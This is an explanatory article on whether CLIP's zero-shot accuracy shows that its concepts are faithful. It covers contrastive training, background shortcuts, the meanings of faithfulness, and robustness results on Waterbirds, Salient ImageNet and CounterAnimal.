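# Does high zero-shot accuracy in CLIP show that its internal concepts are faithful?

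## CLIP, zero-shot accuracy and what a faithful concept is

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up with similar vectors. People can then use CLIP to sort pictures into categories by writing down the category names, without first collecting labelled examples, and its labels are often right. But a correct label doesn't show whether CLIP matched the text to the dog itself or to something else in the picture, such as the lawn or the lead.

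### How the two encoders learn

Researchers call the two networks the image encoder and the text encoder, and they call the output vectors embeddings. Training proceeds in batches. A batch of four images with their captions gives four image vectors and four text vectors, hence sixteen possible pairings, of which four are true and twelve are false. For each pairing the training program computes the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector t:

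cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

Here v · t is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The program then treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the four captions as options (real batches are far larger). It turns the cosines into probabilities and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability of the true caption. It does the same for each caption, with the images as options. Lowering the penalty pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart, which is what "contrastive" means. The penalty depends only on matching, so encoding any visible detail that helps single out a caption can lower it, whether or not that detail belongs to the object.

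Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The network cuts the image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network converts each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and adds one more vector, the class token, to the start of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every image. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between the vectors, and the class token's final state represents the whole image. Everything the class token holds about a particular image therefore comes from the patches, and information from background patches reaches it in the same way as information from patches of the object.

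### Zero-shot classification, step by step

"Zero-shot" means the model has had no training on the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the following procedure.

1. Write a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a polar bear".
2. Pass each text through the text encoder and keep the resulting vectors.
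3. Pass the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine between the image vector and each text vector.
5. Multiply the cosines by a scale factor and turn them into probabilities. CLIP learns this factor in training, with a cap of 100.
6. Give the image the label with the highest probability.

Step 5 uses the softmax function. With scale s and cosines c₁, c₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

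p(k) = exp(s · cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s · cⱼ)

Suppose a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "polar bear", 0.25 with "brown bear" and 0.20 with "lion". Multiplying by 100 gives 28, 25 and 20. Only the differences affect the probabilities, so we can subtract 28 from each score before taking exponentials, which gives 1, about 0.0498 and about 0.0003. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. A cosine gap of 0.03 therefore gives odds of about twenty to one. The 95% also depends on which labels are in the list. Without "polar bear", "brown bear" would have won with a probability above 0.99.

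These six steps don't show which features of the image produced the score. The cosine is a sum over hundreds of coordinates, none of which is labelled "snout" or "snow". Suppose, to invent a figure, that the snow behind the bear contributed 0.04 of the 0.28. The same bear on bare rock would then score 0.24, below "brown bear" at 0.25. But for the snowy photograph, the user would see the same 0.952 if the fur and snout had contributed the whole 0.28.

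Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images that this procedure labels correctly. Two of the papers discussed below report different accuracies, 68.3% and 63.30%, for the same mid-sized CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 object classes. They may differ because accuracy depends on the texts as well as the network.

### The same vectors with a trained classifier on top

Another common way to use CLIP is to keep only the image encoder and train a linear classifier on the vectors it produces for labelled images. For each class k, the classifier learns a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it scores an image with vector v as wₖ · v + bₖ. Zero-shot classification has nearly the same form, with the text vector in place of wₖ. The linear classifier learns its weights from labelled images in one dataset, so they can reflect accidental correlations in that dataset, whereas the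 text vector comes from captions across the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* notes in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit accidental correlations if the training and test data share them.

Several well-known findings about CLIP concern only classifiers trained on its embeddings, not zero-shot classification. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reported that linear classifiers on CLIP embeddings reached 85.0% accuracy on eight classes of truck and 86.5% on sixteen classes of fish. The study also examined why CLIP gives two images similar vectors. That analysis is somewhat more relevant to zero-shot use, because zero-shot classification uses the same image encoder. But it included no class-name texts, so it cannot show how much any feature contributes to a zero-shot label.

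The two kinds of classifier can also differ in the evidence behind their correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared them on one CLIP model in *Beyond Accuracy*, using heatmaps that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the score. They counted the evidence as valid when at least half of the heatmap's total weight fell on the object. On ImageNet, the linear classifier raised accuracy from 63.30% to 76.69%, but the share of correct answers with valid evidence fell from 87.05% to 80.65%. On a set of bird photographs, that share rose from 29.38% to 36.17%. Any error in the heatmaps affects these figures, but they are reason enough to test whether a result for one kind of classifier holds for the other before assuming it does.

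### Which models people mean by "CLIP"

The name CLIP now covers several families of models. OpenAI trained the originals, the non-profit LAION and others trained an open counterpart, OpenCLIP, on published datasets, and Google DeepMind trained SigLIP 2. Unlike the original CLIP, SigLIP 2 is trained to judge each image–text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, and to do further tasks such as writing captions and filling in masked patches (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). The accuracies below come from the same paper and are for models of similar size, with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images.

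| Family | Training data | Training objective | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 400 million pairs, unpublished | Contrastive | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP | Published web datasets such as LAION-2B | Contrastive | 70.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI: 10 billion images, 12 billion texts | Match or mismatch for each pair, plus captioning and masked-patch tasks | 78.2% |

Researchers still use OpenAI's first CLIP models. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran most of the experiments in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* on one of them, saying they chose it because earlier work used it widely, and added two more OpenAI models and the first SigLIP for comparison. This is evidence of use in research, but it doesn't show what companies deploy, and it doesn't cover OpenCLIP or SigLIP 2. Much of what researchers know about CLIP's evidence comes from older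 networks that score about ten points below SigLIP 2 on ImageNet. Some methods also need adapting for SigLIP 2, which has no class token to trace because it forms its image vector with a separate attention step over the patches.

### Features, concepts and scores

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines *core features* as visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and *spurious features* as those that are likely to appear with the object but aren't part of it. For the class "band aid", the adhesive strip is core and the fingers wearing it are spurious. Crowd workers saw what each feature responded to and judged whether it was part of the main object, separate objects or the background. Five workers judged each feature, and a majority classed 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious.

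It is sometimes hard to say whether a feature is essential to a class. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists texture among the non-essential features, along with background and secondary objects. It calls correlations between such features and the class label spurious because they tend to change when the data change. Yet a zebra's stripes are a texture, and most people would count them as part of what a zebra is. Anyone testing a classifier has to decide such cases for each class before the test.

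A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only while that feature accompanies the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that labels cows correctly on grassland but fails on a cow at the beach. The spurious feature is grass, and the shortcut is labeling an image "cow" because it shows grass.

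Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If a model correctly labels 98% of 900 images of cows on grass but only half of 100 images of cows on beaches, its average accuracy is 93.2%. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of object and context where it does worst, is 50%. A common benchmark for this measure is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which combines two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. Researchers now commonly report both numbers, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). To measure worst-group accuracy, someone has to know which contexts matter and sort the test images by them.

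A *concept* is a visual property that people can name, such as "striped", together with the internal quantity that is supposed to represent it. In CLIP that quantity is often a direction in the embedding space. For example, the text encoder turns the phrase "has stripes" into a vector, and the cosine between that vector and an image's vector is the image's stripe score. Other methods find the quantity inside the network. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few components.

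Researchers often check a concept score with *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If the stripe score has an AUROC of 0.9, a random striped image scores higher than a random plain one nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An *attribution* instead measures how much an image region or an internal component contributed to a score. For example, the patches showing water might contribute a third of the score for "duck".

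### Two meanings of "faithful"

People apply the word "faithful" both to explanations and to concepts, and the two uses come apart easily.

A *faithful explanation* of a prediction matches what drove the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies directly here. It advises against testing faithfulness with human judgement or correct labels, because both bring in ideas of what the model *should* have done. Suppose a classifier calls a bird on a lake a waterbird, and an explanation attributes the label to the water. If the water did drive the label, the explanation is faithful, even though water is bad evidence for the label. A heatmap centred on the bird's webbed feet would convince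 most viewers, but it would be unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. That degree is still hard to measure. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the results can vary across models and tasks.

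A *faithful concept* is an internal concept that responds to the property it is named after and affects the label through that property. In the lake example, an internal "water" concept might do both, activating more strongly when water is in the picture and pushing the label towards "waterbird". It would then be faithful even though water is a spurious feature, so faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the label rests on good evidence either.

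The system that Ozdemir and colleagues built shows that an explanation can be faithful in one of the two senses but not the other. It re-expresses CLIP's image and text vectors as scores on named concepts such as "has feathers", then computes each class score as a sum with one term per concept. They call the resulting explanations faithful by construction, which is true of the new classifier's arithmetic because the terms add up to the score. But the new classifier only approximates CLIP. On ImageNet, its combined accuracy on classes included in its own training and classes left out of it was 0.481, compared with 0.530 for CLIP.

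The arithmetic also does not guarantee that the concept names are right. A training setting controls how closely the system must reproduce CLIP's outputs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a high value raised accuracy on the training classes to CLIP's own 0.706 but made the concept names less reliable, because concepts unrelated to the image appeared in the explanations. A lower value reduced accuracy by less than a point and gave concepts that fitted the image.

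Whether a high score shows that CLIP's concepts are faithful depends on three questions, each needing different evidence. The first is whether the label rested on core features, which one can investigate from outside the model by changing the background or covering the object and checking whether the label changes. The second is whether a named concept responds to the property it is named after. Testing this requires images annotated for whether the property is present, including some where it appears without the things that usually accompany it. The third is whether the concept affects the label, which requires changing the internal quantity itself and checking whether the prediction changes.

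Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a "beak" score could track beaks almost perfectly while the label depended on the lake in the image. Another component that a researcher had also named "beak" could strongly affect the label but respond to reeds rather than beaks.

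## Why a correct label does not settle which evidence was used

Two models can reach the same zero-shot accuracy by relying on different evidence. In an invented test of 1,000 animal photos, 900 show the animal against its usual background and 100 show it somewhere unusual.

| | Usual background (900 photos) | Unusual background (100 photos) | All 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 correct (90%) | 90 correct (90%) | 900 correct (90%) |
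| Model B | 882 correct (98%) | 18 correct (18%) | 900 correct (90%) |

Model A is equally accurate on both backgrounds, while model B mislabels more than four in five of the unusual photos. The last column alone doesn't show this difference. If the test had contained only usual photos, model B would have looked like the better model.

Real classifiers also differ in this way. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares ways of training a classifier to tell whether the person in a photo has blond hair. The photos came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with very few blond men, so a classifier can do well by treating men as not blond. Ordinary training gave 92.4% accuracy overall but 50.5% on the group it classified least accurately. A second method, which picks the label that makes the picture most probable under an image-generating model,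 was about one point less accurate overall, at 91.2%, but 19 points more accurate on its worst group, at 69.4%. Neither classifier was CLIP, and the researchers trained both from scratch.

### How much a score guarantees

Overall accuracy does put a floor under accuracy on the unusual photos. Let p be the share of the test with the usual context and A the overall accuracy. Write u for the accuracy on the usual photos and r for the accuracy on the rest. Then

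A = p · u + (1 − p) · r

Since u can't exceed 1, r is lowest when u equals 1, which gives

r ≥ (A − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.90 and A = 0.90, the floor is zero, because all 900 correct labels could have come from the usual photos. With A = 0.97, it is 0.07/0.10, or 70%. The floor stays at zero until A exceeds p. The mid-sized OpenAI model that scores 68.3% on ImageNet would have a floor of about 37% if half the photos showed the usual context, and zero if 70% did. So someone has to count how many photos show the usual context before using the formula.

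The floor also applies to only one named cue at a time. Suppose that 90% of the photos have the usual background and that 90%, independently, have the animal's name printed on them (CLIP does respond to written words). Only 1% of the photos then lack both cues, so CLIP could get all of them wrong and still reach an overall accuracy of 97%. Each further cue shrinks the group that lacks them all, so the floor soon falls to zero.

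A classifier can label the unusual photos correctly and still use the background as evidence. Suppose it answers "polar bear" whenever it detects either the bear or snow. It then labels every polar bear correctly, both on snow and on bare rock. When the bear is on snow, removing either cue alone would not change the label, so it isn't clear that there is a single right answer about which cue produced it. Testing the classifier on an arctic fox on snow would expose the rule, because it would label the fox a polar bear, but collecting more correctly labelled polar bears would not.

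The survey by Ye and colleagues takes its title from Hans, a German horse who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 20th century. Hans was actually responding to his trainer's involuntary movements, but his correct answers were consistent with either explanation.

### The argument from many similar classes

High accuracy on ImageNet is decent evidence that a classifier uses more than the background, because one that used only the background would do very badly on the dataset's 1,000 classes.

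Suppose a test has K classes of equal size and B kinds of background. A classifier that detects only the kind of background must give the same label to every photo with that background. It can therefore get at most one class, or 1/K of the test, right for each kind of background, so its accuracy is at most B/K. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sorts animal photos by 14 kinds of background, such as snow, water and grass. With 14 kinds and 1,000 classes, the limit is 1.4%. To reach 68.3% from backgrounds alone, a model would have to distinguish at least 683 kinds, each tied almost perfectly to its own class. Dog breeds make this even harder because people photograph beagles and basset hounds on the same lawns and sofas.

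I take this to rule out background alone as the explanation for a good ImageNet score.

High accuracy across 1,000 classes does not rule out background as the deciding cue among a few candidates. A model could use shape to narrow the classes down to the bears, then use snow to choose the polar bear. Wang and colleagues found that unusual backgrounds lowered CLIP's accuracy on animals even with all 1,000 ImageNet names as options. CLIP may well use the dog itself to label breeds that share backgrounds, but use the setting to label a class that has a distinctive one, and average accuracy does not separate these cases.

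### CLIP's scores on shifted versions of ImageNet

The other argument for trusting the score is CLIP's robustness, which was reported at its release. Researchers had built new test sets with ImageNet's classes but different kinds of pictures, and models trained on ImageNet were much less accurate on them. A model's accuracy on a new set could be predicted from its accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy above that prediction is called *effective robustness*. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that every zero-shot CLIP model had a large amount of it. Averaged over seven of the new sets, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on them by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that OpenAI's models score well above the predicted accuracy on five of these sets.

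The scores below, for an OpenAI model with 32-pixel patches, come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). Some of the datasets cover only part of the 1,000 classes, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Test set | What it contains | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | The ordinary test photos | 63.38% |
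| ImageNet-V2 | New photos meant to match the originals | 55.96% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as art and cartoons | 69.24% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 42.32% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera views and object positions | 44.14% |
| ImageNet-A | Images selected to be hard for one ImageNet model | 31.44% |

The sketches are the most informative images because many have no scenery. When CLIP labels one of these correctly, it is probably relying on the drawn object. This shows that CLIP can recognize the object without its usual background, but not that it ignores the background in a photo that has one. The bear-or-snow classifier would also label a sketch of a bear correctly, even though it can rely on snow in a photo.

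Wang and colleagues object that the shifted test sets were designed around ImageNet models. ImageNet-A is the clearest example, because its makers selected images that a particular ImageNet-trained network misclassified. A model trained on different data will tend to have different weaknesses, so it can do well on such a set while relying on shortcuts that the set doesn't test.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet photos annotated for ten visual factors. It tested whether each model did better on a factor than its overall accuracy would predict. By this measure, CLIP models did better than the others on six factors, including texture, shape and colour, and worse on pose and partial views. On background they followed the same trend as the other models, although CLIP models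 trained on OpenAI's data handled background changes better than those trained on LAION's. CLIP's advantage in 2021 was real, but it doesn't seem to have extended to background, the cue most often under suspicion.

### Whether CLIP had already seen the test images

Another reply is that the shifted sets may not have been new to CLIP. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises OpenAI's check for overlap as not rigorous and reports similar images in a small subset of the training data.

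Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the open dataset LAION-400M to measure how much overlap between training and test images matters. They found that it contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It labelled 35% of the sketches correctly when they had no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% when they had a duplicate.

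That correlation could have other causes (common subjects may be easier), so the team changed the training data. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, and they trained CLIP again from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%, whereas an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to score about 14%. Overlap therefore explains roughly 5 of the 36 points by which CLIP was ahead. Doing the same for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.48%.

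Other sketches stayed in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how CLIP would do on a style absent from that data. Still, overlap between the training and test data seems a fairly weak explanation for the scores. It also has limited bearing on which evidence CLIP uses to choose a label, because even without overlap, the training data would contain many polar bears on snow, as would any new set of photos from the web.

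### Why contrastive training rewards any useful cue

In training, CLIP has to pick each image's true caption out of a batch. If the image shows a polar bear on ice and the other captions in a small batch describe a wedding, a plate of pasta and a red car, the icy background is enough to pick the right one. The training signal that raises the true caption's score is proportional to one minus the probability CLIP gives that caption, so it is a fiftieth as strong at 99% as at 50%. If the background alone gets CLIP to 99%, this image provides little further training signal to encode the bear. Li and colleagues describe the same process in ordinary classifiers, where an easy cue fits most of the examples and leaves only a weak signal for learning core features.

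A snow-only rule works less well in larger batches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used batches of 33,600 pairs. If three other captions in such a batch described snowy scenes, a model using snow alone would give the correct caption and those three a probability of 25% each, and features of the bear would help to separate them. The snow would still help too, because it rules out captions about brown bears in forests.

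### What the theory proves

Wang and colleagues prove this for a model in which two numbers describe each picture, one for the object and one for the background, and the caption is built from the same two numbers. The object number averages +1 for one of the two classes and −1 for the other, with standard deviation σ. The background number averages +μ or −μ, so μ measures the strength of the background. That sign matches the class with probability q, which is close to 1, in training, but only half the time in the shifted test. Both encoders are linear, and a simplified penalty replaces the logarithm with differences between the similarities of false and true pairs.

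Training on this penalty makes the weights in the image–text score follow the correlations in the training data. When the label text mentions only the object, the score for the +1 class is approximately

(1 + σ²) · object + μ(2q − 1) · background

The background has a weight even though the label text doesn't mention it, because that background repeatedly appeared with captions that named the object. For a picture of the +1 class with the other class's background, a positive score gives the right label. If σ is 1, q approaches 1, and we ignore random variation in the background, that score averages 2 − μ², with a standard deviation of 2.

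- If μ = 1, the average is 1 and the model is right about 69% of the time.
- If μ = 2, the average is −2 and the model is right about 16% of the time.

The theorem concerns strong backgrounds. When μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, which is 1.5 here, the model does no better than a coin toss on pictures whose background conflicts with the class, and does well where the two agree. (The published proof uses 2μq − 1 as the background's weight, which agrees with the stated data model only when μ = 1. Using the weight above changes the error rates but not this conclusion.)

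The case of μ = 1 comes from *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with the same penalty and almost the same data model. It proves that ordinary supervised training gets at most a third of the conflicting pictures right, against 69% for contrastive training. Supervised training favours the background because the background varies less than the object. Contrastive training also has to tell apart captions within a class, which gives more weight to an object whose appearance varies, provided the captions describe the variation. If they don't, contrastive training's accuracy on these pictures falls to 50%. The two papers' results differ mainly because one makes the background stronger than the object and the other makes them equally strong.

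Wang and colleagues also claim that CLIP's objective adds no robustness of its own. The theorem doesn't cover supervised training, so it can't establish this alone, and they rely on experiments for the comparison. In one, they fine-tuned OpenAI models on nine kinds of object, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, and then tested them with the colours changed. Neither contrastive nor supervised training made the models robust, and neither was consistently better. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 97.89% on familiar colours to 21% on changed ones after contrastive training with captions that named only the object, and from 94.78% to 1.33% after supervised training. With a different image encoder, accuracy on changed colours was 0.78% after contrastive training and 5.33% after supervised training.

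But captions such as "a photo of a dog" are little more than labels, and Xue and colleagues predict that contrastive training loses its advantage with such captions. Before fine-tuning, the vision transformer lost less than two points when the colours changed. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model trained with the contrastive objective learns a new shortcut from a narrow dataset, but it is weaker evidence of what CLIP learned from 400 million varied image-text pairs.

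*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) gives better evidence that CLIP's robustness advantage comes mainly from its training data. It compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet images. On most of the shifted test sets, the two followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Xue and colleagues dispute that data is the only source of the advantage. In their experiments on two caption datasets, contrastively trained models were more robust than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But those experiments trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders, so they don't settle the question either.

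Wang and colleagues' theorem requires a background feature that correlates almost perfectly with the object's caption and outweighs the object. Real polar bears also appear in zoos, so their background varies. Wang and colleagues call their two-feature setting "simplistic", yet they also write that CLIP will fail whenever any background feature correlates with the object's caption, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports. The theorem does establish that contrastive training offers no general protection against shortcuts. Whether the background outweighs the object for a particular class in a particular CLIP model has to be measured.

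## Test the same labels on unusual backgrounds

Testing the same labels on photos without a given background can show how much CLIP relies on it. If accuracy falls, the background may have been helping. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a cue that might stand in for a label, such as snow for "polar bear".
2. Collect or make photos of the object without the cue. If possible, add photos of the cue with a different object, such as an arctic fox on snow.
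3. Use the same candidate labels and the same prompt wording for every photo.
4. Report accuracy separately for each combination of object and background, along with the number of photos in each.

The candidate labels have to stay fixed because dropping a similar label such as "brown bear" can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Each group also needs a fair number of photos. If accuracy is a on n photos with the usual background and b on m photos with the unusual one, the standard error of the gap is

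√( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m )

With accuracies of 90% and 80% on 100 photos each, the standard error of the gap is 5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0 to 20 points. With 400 photos each, the range narrows to about 5 to 15 points.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water, so any bird can be put over either background. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) trained their own CLIP model and tested it zero-shot on the dataset's 5,794 test images, with three candidate labels.

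| | Over water | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Landbirds | 38.8% | 71.7% |

Accuracy for each kind of bird was about 32 points lower over the background that didn't match its name, which is hard to explain unless the background affected the label. If pictures of land were just harder, accuracy for both kinds would have been lower over land. The researchers report similar trends for OpenAI's CLIP. They also trained a modified model that combined the image patches differently and started from pre-trained encoders. Its gaps were only 2.0 and 4.1 points, so the pasted birds are recognisable on either background.

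An average can hide most of these differences in accuracy between groups. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds over land and 1,057 waterbirds over water, but only 184 landbirds over water and 56 waterbirds over land. Researchers commonly weight the four test accuracies by these proportions, though *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) does not. Weighting the accuracies above this way gives an average of 72.0%, even though the model correctly classifies fewer than four in ten landbirds over water.

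Published Waterbirds scores for zero-shot CLIP vary widely. Roder and Schweighofer report a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% and an overall accuracy of 60.0%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 83.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and 72.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The last two figures show that the choice of CLIP model matters, and the label text probably matters too. Rubinstein and colleagues compared each image with the names of individual bird species, then sorted the winning species into land or sea birds, so calling a mallard a different species of duck still counts as correct. If the candidate labels are "landbird" and "waterbird" instead, the labels themselves include words for the background, and a picture of a lake with no bird in it may match "waterbird" fairly well. Anyone quoting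 a Waterbirds score for CLIP should therefore give the model and the exact labels.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested CLIP on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, jungle and snow. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was between 79.6% and 92.4%, depending on the version of the test. The researchers attribute the good scores to the number of dog photos in large training datasets and to the lack of a strong link between these breeds and these backgrounds. The second reason limits what we can conclude from the scores. Spawrious ties each breed to certain backgrounds in its training images, but zero-shot CLIP never trains on them. Unless corgis also tend to appear on beaches in web photos, moving a corgi off the beach doesn't remove a cue for CLIP. A useful test has to break an association CLIP could have learned from its own training data,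 such as polar bears with snow.

### Adding noise outside the object

Another approach is to add noise to part of the original photo. Salient ImageNet uses crowd workers' judgements of which features are core and which are spurious. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. For each test image, they made a mask of the regions that activated core features and enlarged it, because the original masks often missed part of the object. They then measured accuracy once with random noise on everything outside the mask and once with noise inside it.

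Relative core sensitivity is the gap between the two accuracies divided by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average. For example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 69.32% with noise outside the object and 58.92% with noise on it, a gap of 10.40 points and an average of 64.12%. The largest gap with that average would be between 100% and 28.24%, or 71.76 points, so the relative core sensitivity is 10.40/71.76, or about 14.5%. A higher figure means the model depends more on the object relative to its surroundings.

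| Model | No noise | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.08% | 65.41% | 55.83% | 12.16% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.62% | 69.32% | 58.92% | 14.48% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.71% | 55.85% | 31.18% | 28.34% |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 88.68% | 83.51% | 71.45% | 26.76% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 46.39% |

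The two CLIP vision transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of the 42 models in the study. They still depended more on the object than on the rest of the picture, since noise on the object lowered their accuracy by more than twice as many points as noise elsewhere.

I'd give this result less weight than the Waterbirds one, for a few reasons.

Noise makes a region harder to make out without erasing it, so the 58.92% does not show that CLIP named objects it couldn't see. Noise behind the object can also lower accuracy in a model that never used the background as evidence, because attention carries information from the noisy patches to the class token. The comparison with ImageNet models is uneven because they had probably trained on the test images. The test set and its companion training set total 1,281,167 images, exactly the size of ImageNet's training set.

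### CounterAnimal

Pasted birds and noisy backgrounds look artificial. Wang and colleagues used real photographs for their test set, CounterAnimal. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, for animals on ImageNet's class list and took the latest 300 to 800 photos of each. They removed photos that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or filled less than half the frame. They labelled the rest by background.

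The next step was to run one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as options. They kept an animal if this model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became that animal's easy group, and the one with the lowest became its hard group. The finished set covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones. These are five of the classes, with the scores of the model that Wang and colleagues used for the selection:

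| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

Sky is the easy background for vultures but the hard one for flamingos, so a general difficulty with sky can't explain both rows. Averaged over all 45 classes, the model's accuracy was 67.13% on the easy photos and 36.95% on the hard ones.

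Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models on the same photos. In the model names below, B, L and bigG stand for model sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
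| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.36% | 64.24% | 16.12 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |

Larger models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop nearly halved between ViT-B/16 and ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind made little difference. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop for ViT-B/16 by less than a point. Better data helped more, as models trained on the strictly filtered DataComp-1B had smaller drops than those trained on the larger LAION-2B at both model sizes in the table.

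The difference between 23.51 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 9.39 for the DataComp ViT-L/14 comes from several of these changes. When the changes are made one at a time, smaller patches account for 7.0 points of the difference, a larger network (with slightly smaller patches again) for 1.4, and different training data for 5.7. Making the changes in another order would give somewhat different shares.

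A model's accuracy can also drop by fewer points simply because the model makes fewer mistakes overall. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was wrong on 30.87% of the easy photos and 54.38% of the hard ones, so its error rate was 1.76 times as high on the hard ones. The DataComp ViT-L/14 was wrong on 10.71% and 20.10%, a ratio of 1.88. Its accuracy dropped by far fewer points, but it was still almost twice as likely to make a mistake on unusual backgrounds. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which takes accuracy on easy photos into account.

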